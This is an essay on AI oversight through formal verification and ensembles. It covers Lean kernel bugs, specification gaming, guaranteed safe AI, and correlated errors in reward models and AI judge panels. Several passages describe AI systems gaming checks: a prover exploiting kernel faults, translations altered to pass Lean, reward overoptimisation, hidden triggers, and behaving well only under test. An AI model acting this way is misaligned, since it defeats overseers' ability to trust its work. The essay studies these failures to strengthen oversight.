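Linden and colleagues list theorem-proving machines among their examples of Leibnizian inquirers, and Lean fits the design closely. Churchman's Leibnizian inquirer starts with innate ideas and takes no inputs. Lean's innate ideas are its rules of inference and three standard axioms. Its libraries are fact nets in which each theorem rests on earlier ones, and people can extend them without rereading the existing proofs. For example, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem works only for prime exponents from 17 upwards. Other mathematicians had already formalised a proof that covers the smaller odd primes, since it holds for a class of primes that includes every odd prime below 37.

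Lean does not fit Churchman's model perfectly. His inquirer ranks its nets by some criterion and can recognise the best one when it reaches it. Lean has no such criterion and accepts any valid proof, whether or not anyone needs the theorem. Someone outside the system must decide which statements are worth proving, and for software that is harder than proving them.

One can also ask what supports the axioms and rules themselves. Logicians already knew that Lean's rules are consistent, meaning free of contradiction, exactly if standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) establishes a closer match by showing that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Anyone who accepts ordinary mathematics therefore has nearly the same reason to accept Lean's rules. Gödel showed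 that no consistent system this strong can prove its own consistency, so the search for further support ends where mathematicians are content to stop, which is at set theory.

### Bugs in the kernel

Even if its rules are correct, a proof checker can accept a false proof when its code has a bug. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The kernel had failed to check one part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. De Moura's team had a fix ready an hour after another researcher reported the cause.

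Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written by other people in another programming language. Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but the version in use had an unrelated fault, recently fixed by its maintainers, that let the proof through. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault. Either way, a supervisor should expect that a capable prover under pressure to succeed will find weaknesses in the checker as well as proofs.

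In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) was sceptical of second checkers. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he thinks storing complete proofs for others to recheck is not worthwhile. He prefers an older design by Robin Milner, in which the programming language ensures that only the rules of inference can create a theorem, so nobody needs to store the proof. But two days later de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught every one. These came from a deliberate search, so Paulson may still be right about everyday practice, but the search is a better guide for oversight, where the supervisor is worried about a prover that looks for faults. A stored proof also lets the supervisor use a checker that shares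 no code with the prover's system.

The second checker must be independent of the first, though. A third kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug because it had copied the official kernel's treatment of the definitions in question, just as reviewers who learned from the same manual share its mistakes. Lean has since added four alternative kernels to its distribution, and one command runs a proof through all of them. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura says that the method doesn't yet scale to proofs of tens of millions of lines, which are too long for anyone to read.

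### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

The largest of these is a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totaling some 15,000 pages. Its history raises the question of what mathematicians accept as proof, and Remmert and Waldecker use it in *Big mathematics* to study the roles of trust and consensus. Hardly anyone can have checked the whole argument, so most mathematicians who used the classification relied on a Lockean guarantor.

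Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days and obtained a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, 43.1 million lines long. Rewriting the literature in Lean exposed many errors. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and forgotten hypotheses, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which much of the classification depends. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe another way to prove it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

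This is mixed evidence about consensus. The experts had been right about the classification for decades, and they were right about this theorem too, but a faulty argument remained in print, so their agreement was better evidence for the conclusion than for the reasoning behind it.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete machine-checked proof in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The agents worked from a shared graph of statements that showed what still needed proving. The finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems and only the three standard axioms. Xena's *FLT* (2026) confirms that the code compiles and passes an automated check that compares what it proves with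 the intended statement.

Buzzard adds that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" new about Fermat from the result, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure of the theorem. Those are odds of 999 to 1, so even a check that multiplied them by a thousand would only raise his confidence to 99.9999 per cent. The same check is far more useful for claims that start with poor odds. When a large prize for a proof of Fermat's theorem was announced in 1908, it drew 621 wrong proofs within a year. If there had also been one correct proof, a checker that accepted every correct proof and one wrong proof in a million would have left odds of about 1,600 to 1 in favour of any proof it accepted. AI systems now produce mathematics faster than experts can read it, so supervisors are in a similar position to the prize committee.

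### The right proof of the wrong statement

The kernel guarantees that the proof fits the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is the one people had in mind. Xena gives an example in which someone types Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean as a claim about all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and all *n* of at least 3. This version is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but it looks right and it compiles.

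That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could then prove the statement, and the failure would lead people to recheck it. The dangerous mistakes make a statement easier to prove, so a proof can pass the check and look like a success.

Axiom's classification shows how hard it can be to check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of these groups carefully. He regards the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is strong evidence that no bad definition dropped an exceptional group from the list, because the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would then be false and unprovable. But it offers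 less protection against a definition that lets in too much. In the extreme case, if one of the families accidentally included every finite group, the theorem would be trivial. Checking the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easier for Anthropic, because Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, already contained a statement of the theorem to compare with.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Lean code accompanied about 290 of the theorems. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of these, or 13 per cent, does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries. The 13 per cent measures how often readers would be misled if they assumed that the Lean code covered the main theorem. It is not a rate of mistranslation, because OpenAI never said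 that the code for these papers did so. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining statements are wrong, but says that nobody has systematically checked them.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found real mistranslations. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, but the paper shows that the formal proof does not correspond to the written one. It also notes that an AI whose only goal is to get its translation past Lean can quietly change the meaning until it passes. The paper proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. The examples seem more worrying than this theorem, because the theorem covers every possible text, while a hospital needs only one claim translated and its staff can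 explain what they meant. If the formal statement is faithful, a checked proof shows that the claim is true, however bad the written argument was. But the formal proof may be no help at all to a supervisor who wants to rely on the written argument, for instance to apply it elsewhere.

### A sorting routine that returns nothing

Software has no centuries-old literature that already states what should be proved. Suppose the hospital asks for a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that, for every input list, each number in the output must be no smaller than the one before it. A routine that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof takes one line, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

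Requiring the output to have the same length as the input does not help much, because the routine can still turn 3, 1, 2 into 0, 0, 0. If every output number must also occur in the input, the routine can return 1, 1, 1. The specification works if it requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number occurring exactly as often as before. Together with the ordering requirement, this leaves only one possible answer for any list of numbers.

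Even this specification covers only the answer. A routine that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one satisfies both clauses, but 20 numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, and trying a billion per second could take 77 years. And if the list contains patients' ages, the routine could copy it to a public file while sorting and still meet the specification.

For the records program, the natural theorem is about queries:

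for every user *u*, record *r* and reachable state *s*: if the query open(*u*, *r*) returns the record in state *s*, then *u*'s clearance in *s* is at least the level of *r*

A program that never shows anyone anything satisfies this specification, just as the empty list counted as sorted. The specification omits the requirement that users with clearance get the record in time for an emergency. The theorem also takes the clearance table as given, so the proof remains valid even if the table is wrong.

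The theorem also doesn't cover data that leaves the database other than through a query. The program may write a nightly backup that any technician can open, or a log that records the diagnosis whenever a search fails. A stronger specification would require that if two states of the database differ only in records above a user's clearance, everything the user can observe is the same in both. Computer scientists call this property noninterference. It rules out leaks through error messages and stored copies as well as queries, but only if the definition of "observe" includes them, so somebody still has to think of the backup. It also forbids things the hospital wants, such as a count of free beds on a psychiatric ward. The specification needs a separate clause for each exception, and any of these clauses can be wrong.

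These omissions correspond to a distinction that safety engineers have long drawn. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that meeting the requirements would make it safe in its real surroundings. Verification can in principle be perfect, but validation relies on assumptions about the environment, which they describe as often the most difficult and fault-prone part. They also include under verification a task they call innocuity, which means showing that anything nobody asked for does no harm. The unrequested backup falls under innocuity. Logs are awkward because Bloomfield and Rushby count logging as potentially critical in itself, citing the British Post Office's Horizon system, whose failures were very hard to demonstrate conclusively.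 The hospital therefore needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct who opened which file without revealing the file's contents.

Suppose that one in five unsafe programs leaks only through channels the theorem doesn't cover, such as backups or logs, and that the prover proves the theorem for every safe program. The checker then accepts all the safe programs and at least 20 per cent of the unsafe ones, so a safe program is at most 5 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. Using a kernel that errs once in a billion proofs instead of once in a million leaves that limit at 5. If the prover succeeds on only half of the safe programs, the limit drops to 2.5. If the developer also trains the AI system on whether its programs pass, the share of flaws outside the theorem will probably rise, because training does not penalize those flaws.

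### Verified programs written by AI

One of Lean's new kernels, con-leche, shows what AI can now do in this area. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent, meaning that everything the kernel accepts holds in a model built from set theory. De Moura says Claude worked "under heavy supervision" by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. When checking Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds. Breitner then used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. Having both versions helps guard against compiler bugs, because the two languages' compilers are unlikely to share the same one.

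Con-leche is close to the ideal case. Mathematicians can state exactly what a proof checker is meant to do, and experts had already worked out the theory of Lean's rules that the proof depends on. Even so, the official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so one proof checker is again testing another, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent.

Access control has a longer record of success with a simpler tool, the SMT solver, which answers questions in a restricted logical language without anyone having to write a proof. According to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, such solvers run a billion times a day in the security controls of Amazon's S3 storage service. This is the case closest to the hospital's problem, but part of its success may come from repetition. It makes sense for engineers to think very hard about a question they will ask a billion times, whereas the hospital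 would need a new specification for each AI-written program.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act in the world. Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model, ideally a proof that others can check. Without such a proof, they would accept an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or even an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as computing power grows.

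The proof needs a world model because "never harm a patient" is a claim about patients, which reasoning about code alone cannot establish. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate, which means allowing for more possibilities than can really occur. For example, the hospital might not know which nurses leave themselves logged in, so its model could assume that anyone on a ward can use any of that ward's accounts. If the records are safe under that assumption, they are safe whichever nurses stay logged in, as long as people use only their own ward's accounts. But an over-cautious model may allow so many possibilities that nothing useful can be proved.

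They argue that this effort is needed because tests cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A developer might also have planted a trigger that testers could not feasibly find, and a system that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in tests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failure is only about even. Airliners must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing for that long would take about 115,000 years.

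But airliners meet this standard without a mathematical model of everything that might happen to them. If careful design and analysis have made engineers 95 per cent confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, they can take *n* hours without failure as grounds for expecting roughly 10*n* more. They can therefore start with a small fleet and use each year's experience to justify the next year's flying. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that tests alone are inadequate, but that doesn't mean a full world model is necessary. The engineers' method may not work for AI, though, because it requires a nearly complete understanding of the critical parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for neural networks. The records program doesn't have this problem because, although an AI wrote it, it consists of ordinary code that people can analyse with ordinary methods.

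Dalrymple led the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. The programme set out to build systems of this type. The 2026 results on Fermat and the classification greatly weaken the objection, reasonable two years earlier, that nobody would ever write the enormous proofs required. But these successes concern only the verifier. Both theorems are about abstract objects that have no surroundings to model, and mathematicians had agreed on what the theorems meant long before the agents began.

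### When the world model is wrong

The main objection to guaranteed safety follows from this. A proof about the physical or social world is only as good as the world model it starts from, and the kernel will accept a valid deduction even if that model is false. Churchman's Leibnizian inquirer has the same weakness. "Harm" and "cause" are also difficult to define, even before anyone tries to model a particular setting such as a hospital. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but they point to formal proposals for defining both terms and suggest that public deliberation should ideally settle which risks are acceptable.

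Part of their answer is to replace certainty with probability. The verifier can work with many world models at once, weighted by plausibility, and report an upper limit on the overall risk. This helps with uncertainty about quantities, such as how often staff lose their passes, but much less with uncertainty about what the modellers left out, because a model that nobody wrote gets no weight. The overall risk is at most the risk within the models plus the chance that all of them are wrong. If the hospital thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its modellers forgot some way for records to leave the building, then even a proof that the risk within the models is at most one in a million shows only that the overall risk is at most about 2 per cent. Over-approximation works better for such omissions because it can cover a whole class of behaviour without anyone having to predict it.

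Proponents can also limit their claims to narrow domains, which is their strongest reply. Amazon's access checks work because the language is simple and the question precise. For systems with AI components, Bloomfield and Rushby similarly recommend surrounding the parts that nobody can fully understand with simpler "guards" that engineers can. In the hospital, every request for a record could pass through a small gate that only checks the clearance. The proof would then have to cover perhaps a few hundred lines, instead of all 30,000, and the claim that no other path to the database exists. But the gate could not detect an allergy missing from the AI's summary of a record, and much of what people want from AI systems is more like an accurate summary than an access check.

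The remaining reply is to monitor the assumptions while the system runs. A nightly job could compare the clearance table with the personnel department's list and lock the records of any ward where they disagree. This addresses a weakness that proof cannot, but it departs from the Leibnizian design because the premise now depends on observation. Monitoring works best for assumptions that are easy to measure and whose failure does no lasting damage before the alarm. Clearances are easy to measure, but a wrong one may do lasting damage, because a clerk can read a psychiatric file in a minute and locking the records later does not undo the disclosure. Monitoring is also limited to assumptions that somebody has written down. The hospital is more likely to discover a forgotten backup if a second team, which has not seen the first team's model, draws its own map of where the records go.

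## Ensembles of different models, where fit across several views is the guarantee

A second map of where the hospital's records go is useful because its makers will probably forget different things from the first map's makers. Ensembles are based on the same reasoning. Several models assess the same item, and a rule combines their assessments. Developers of language models use ensembles of reward models in training and panels of AI judges in evaluation, and some divide the items between an AI judge and people.

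An ensemble can follow either of two of Churchman's designs, the Lockean or the Kantian. It is Lockean if all its models assess an item in the same way and the majority verdict stands. A Kantian ensemble needs models that represent the problem differently, and data from outside the ensemble that show which models to switch off. Courtney and colleagues give the example of econometric models from competing political parties, which produce different interpretations of the same economic figure. Five copies of one party's model would produce the same interpretation, but that would not be evidence that the party's economics is right.

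### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers out of 10. Answer A gets 7, 7, 8, 7 and 1, and answer B gets 5 from each.

| **Rule** | **Answer A** | **Answer B** | **Winner** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | A |
| Majority vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Minimum | 1 | 5 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2.8 | 5 | B |

The mean and the vote treat the score of 1 as a mistake by one model. The other two rules allow that this model may have detected something the others missed, much as the hospital did when it let a single objection block approval. If all five models gave A a 7, A would win under every rule, even if it were wrong.

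Two further methods need more information. Weighting by record gives more influence to models that were right in the past, so somebody must know the correct answers to past questions. Routing by confidence lets an AI judge decide the items it is sure about and sends the rest to people.

### Reward-model ensembles since 2023

Training against a single reward model tends to improve the answers at first and then make them worse by the true standard, which is called overoptimisation. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences, and in one version a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among people. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the minimum score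 or penalising variance between the scores practically eliminated overoptimisation. Using the mean did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from real people and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They built 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about answers from a model trained against one of them. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did best. On one summarising task, such an ensemble picked summaries that beat the original model's 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3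 per cent for the average single model.

But the trained model also learned to produce features that every member of the ensemble overvalued. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 per cent of the answers were lists, and this rose to roughly 50 per cent after training with the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task. On another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers far from the reward models' training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Coste's experiment was less likely to reveal this, because its gold standard was itself a reward model and may have had some of the same weaknesses.

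Much of the later work reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that share one network with several outputs, average the models' parameters, or combine specialised "experts" inside one model. Ensembles also have theoretical support. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that training against a reward close enough to the true one also improves the true reward, and derives how fast averaging several reward models closes the gap between the two. How close the average can get in practice depends on whether the models' errors cancel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four evaluator models from different developers jointly rewarded a model for solving school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it declined while the ensemble's reward kept rising.

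### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Suppose *n* judges score an item, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*. The variance of their average error is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, divided by *n*²:

Var(average error) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If *m* judges were fully independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would average out error equally well:

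m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys in which neighbours give similar answers. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes as well as scores of this kind. For nine judges with *r* = 0.5, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more judges helps very little, because the number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

The correlation must be measured between the judges' errors rather than their verdicts, because two excellent judges will agree on nearly everything by both being right, and that agreement is no reason to discount them.

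Suppose the hospital uses nine AI judges, each as accurate as the reviewers described earlier, who object to 5 per cent of sound programs and 30 per cent of flawed ones. The management approves a program only if all nine accept it. If the judges' errors were independent, a sound program would be about 16 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Now suppose that half the time all nine give the same verdict for the same reason, and otherwise they judge independently, which makes *r* equal to 0.5. The ratio drops to about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for a single judge.

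### What recent panels were worth

Kohli (2026) writes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues popularised panels by showing that several small, varied models could outperform one large judge. Kohli assembled nine models from seven families and gave them tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to be wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

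*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges of different strengths on pairs of answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops.

| **Panel** | **Judges** | **Average correlation** | **Worth** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
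| Hossain and colleagues: small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading models and five small ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

Some of Kohli's items are ambiguous, so an "error" on them may be a defensible reading that most people did not share. This probably explains only a little of the result, since the panel was equivalent to 2.0 independent judges on a separate test whose answers did not depend on a popular vote. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Polling one model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among repeated votes from the Qwen3 models it tested, so nine such votes are equivalent to less than 1.1 independent judges.

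Coming from different developers is weak evidence that two models are independent. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

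Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern. Their leading models shared many errors with one another but few with the small open models, with which their average error correlation was 0.07. Mixing the two groups therefore made the panel's errors less correlated, but it did not always make the majority more accurate, because the small models also made many more mistakes. On one dataset the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. On another, where the leading models were weaker, the mixed panel was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with their 68.0 per cent.

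Panels often fail to beat their best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the correct answer often lost the vote. *SLMJury* (2026) tried every three-judge jury from its top five models, and the best jury beat the best judge by 0.06 points. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its 21 judges.

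Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, since finding that judge requires the correct answers. On Kohli's main dataset, the panel scored 72.0 per cent and the best judge 71.8, but a judge picked at random would have averaged only 67.5. A hospital that cannot tell which model is best may reasonably use a panel to protect against choosing a bad one, though it shouldn't treat a unanimous verdict as nine separate confirmations.

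### Judges that favour models like themselves

Correlated errors also bias a judge when it reviews a similar model. If both make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this similarity with CAPA, a relative of kappa. CAPA measures how much two models agree beyond what independent models of the same accuracy would. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

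Nine judge models then marked free-text answers to hard questions without seeing the solutions. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, so the higher marks were not only due to similar models being better. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51 per cent to 41. Excluding a model from judging its own work therefore does not remove the bias.

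Kim and colleagues found that judges also underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the right answer as an error. In scalable oversight, the supervisor is by definition weaker than the model it judges, so this is the normal situation. A panel of weaker judges with the same misconception would penalise the stronger model for its correct answer.

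Even a different type of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared panels of language models with a judge that is not a language model. A panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases where this judge was confidently wrong. Some of the reference labels may be wrong, which would make the agreement weaker evidence of shared error. But distinguishing a shared error from a wrong label requires evidence from outside the panel.

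### Sending doubtful items to people

People make mistakes too, but perhaps different ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with it.

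The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences, and the majority verdict of human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, the human majority was right on 71.3 per cent and the AI on 60.5 per cent. Using the human verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain is small because human verdicts replaced the AI's on only 15 per cent of the sentences.

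Showing raters what the AI had found on the web, without its reasoning or verdict, brought the combined accuracy to 91.3 per cent. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to agree with it even when it was wrong. The effect of the web evidence is hard to separate from the effect of practice, because the assisted ratings came later and from a pool that included people who had done the task before. In a later round, unassisted raters had improved so much that the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

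This scheme is closer to Kantian inquiry than a panel of similar models is, because its two kinds of judge work differently and known answers determine where one should defer to the other. Its weakness is that it measures the AI's confidence by agreement among the AI's own samples, so a consistent misconception is scored as high confidence. From the published figures, about 125 of the AI's errors were on sentences it was confident about. No person would review these sentences under the scheme, so better reviewers could not correct the errors. They made up roughly 60 per cent of the errors that remained after routing, and about three-quarters when the raters were assisted.

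### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Software engineers met the problem of correlated errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the majority's output is taken as correct. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), using 27 versions written independently at two universities. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

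Programs written by teams that never met can still fail together, because the teams may all find the same inputs hard. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and on none of the others. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together once in a million inputs. But because both fail only on hard inputs, they fail together on a hundredth of those, or once in 10,000 inputs overall.

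Shared difficulty explains less for language models. Kohli controlled for it by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, and most of the panel's shortfall remained. The models seem to share misconceptions as well as difficulties.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson doubted in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990) that minor changes in how the teams worked would do much to reduce shared failures. Their doubt matters again because AI has made extra versions cheap to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of one specification. The hospital could now order nine records programs instead of one. But if the specification omits backups, all nine may leak records through them, and the vote among their outputs would be unanimous.

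### Why hurricane forecasters can trust an ensemble

Hurricane forecasting shows that combining different kinds of models can work. Some calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's model learned to forecast from data. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2024?* explains that consensus models typically average four to six individual ones. The National Hurricane Center reports that a consensus tends to outperform even its best member, and that the best individual model changes almost every year.

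Averaging suits storm forecasting because errors in position can cancel. If one model's forecast is 60 kilometres too far west and another's is 40 kilometres too far east, their average is off by 10 kilometres. Verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe" can't be averaged this way, so the other models can correct a wrong verdict only by outvoting it.

DeepMind's model has complicated the case for consensus. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the model forecast storms' paths best in the 2025 Atlantic season, ahead of the Center's official forecast and HCCA, a leading consensus model. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it has stayed ahead in 2026. As of September 6, however, it had predicted storms' strength only about as well as the official forecast, and HCCA had done best.

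So a single new model, DeepMind's, has outperformed the ensemble on one question but not on the other. Forecasters know this because they can eventually measure the path each storm took. Without those measurements, they couldn't tell whether a model that often disagreed with the rest was the best of them or the worst. A rule that favored agreement would have given DeepMind's model less weight on the question where it was more accurate.

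### When no outcome arrives

Much of the work that scalable oversight is meant for has no outcome, like the storm's path, to check the judges against. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the judges' scores alone cannot make up for this. Suppose each score is the true quality plus that judge's error, and five judges give a program 8, 8, 9, 8 and 7. The true quality may be 8, with errors of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. It may also be 3, with errors of 5, 5, 6, 5 and 4. Both explanations produce the same scores, so no calculation on the scores can show which is correct without further assumptions. Disagreement reveals the errors that judges make separately, which averaging already reduces.

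Selecting answers by score makes the judges' shared errors more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that when a developer generates *K* answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, the expected amount by which that score exceeds the answer's true quality can grow in proportion to √(log K). Going from ten answers to a thousand raises the upper limit on this excess by a factor of about 1.7. Adding judges would reduce the excess caused by their separate errors, but not the excess caused by errors they share.

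Without outcomes, the hospital also cannot repair its ensemble. It has no record to use in weighting the judges or deciding when a person should take over, and it cannot measure *r*. Even a low measured correlation can be misleading. Hossain and colleagues altered their test data so that a subgroup of biased judges misled the majority on up to a fifth of the items. The panel then appeared to be worth 6.0 judges, up from 3.4, even though its majority had become less reliable. The researchers recommend checking a panel against about 100 trusted labels before relying on it, and again when the task changes.

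Partial outcomes may also be misleading, because a leaked psychiatric file can go unnoticed in a way that a hurricane cannot. If the hospital scores its models by known leaks, a model that calls everything safe will build up an excellent record until someone discovers a leak.

### Telling an ensemble from a vote at the hospital

A designer can find out which kind of ensemble a hospital has by planting flaws in copies of the records program and recording which flaws each member misses. If the members miss the same flaws, they provide only one view, regardless of who made them. The designer should then ask what observation would lead the hospital to switch a member off. If the only possible answer is that the other members disagree with it, the hospital is relying on consensus as its guarantee.

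Five language models that read the code and answer "safe" or "unsafe" would probably fail both parts of this test. They may all overlook the missing check on stored copies, and none of them can see the clearance table. The hospital could replace them with three models of different things:

- A permission model lists who may open which record and predicts which requests the program will refuse.
- A flow model maps every place to which the program copies patients' data.
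- A usage model, built from the old system's logs, predicts which records each job normally opens.

Each model makes predictions that a trial on invented patients can check. For example, the hospital can give an invented patient a nonsense word found nowhere else as a diagnosis, run the program for a week, and search every disk for that word. If the word turns up in a nightly backup that the flow model does not include, the model is wrong and the hospital must correct or replace it. If an error in the clearance table suddenly lets a clerk open psychiatric notes, that access would fit the permission model but stand out in the usage model.

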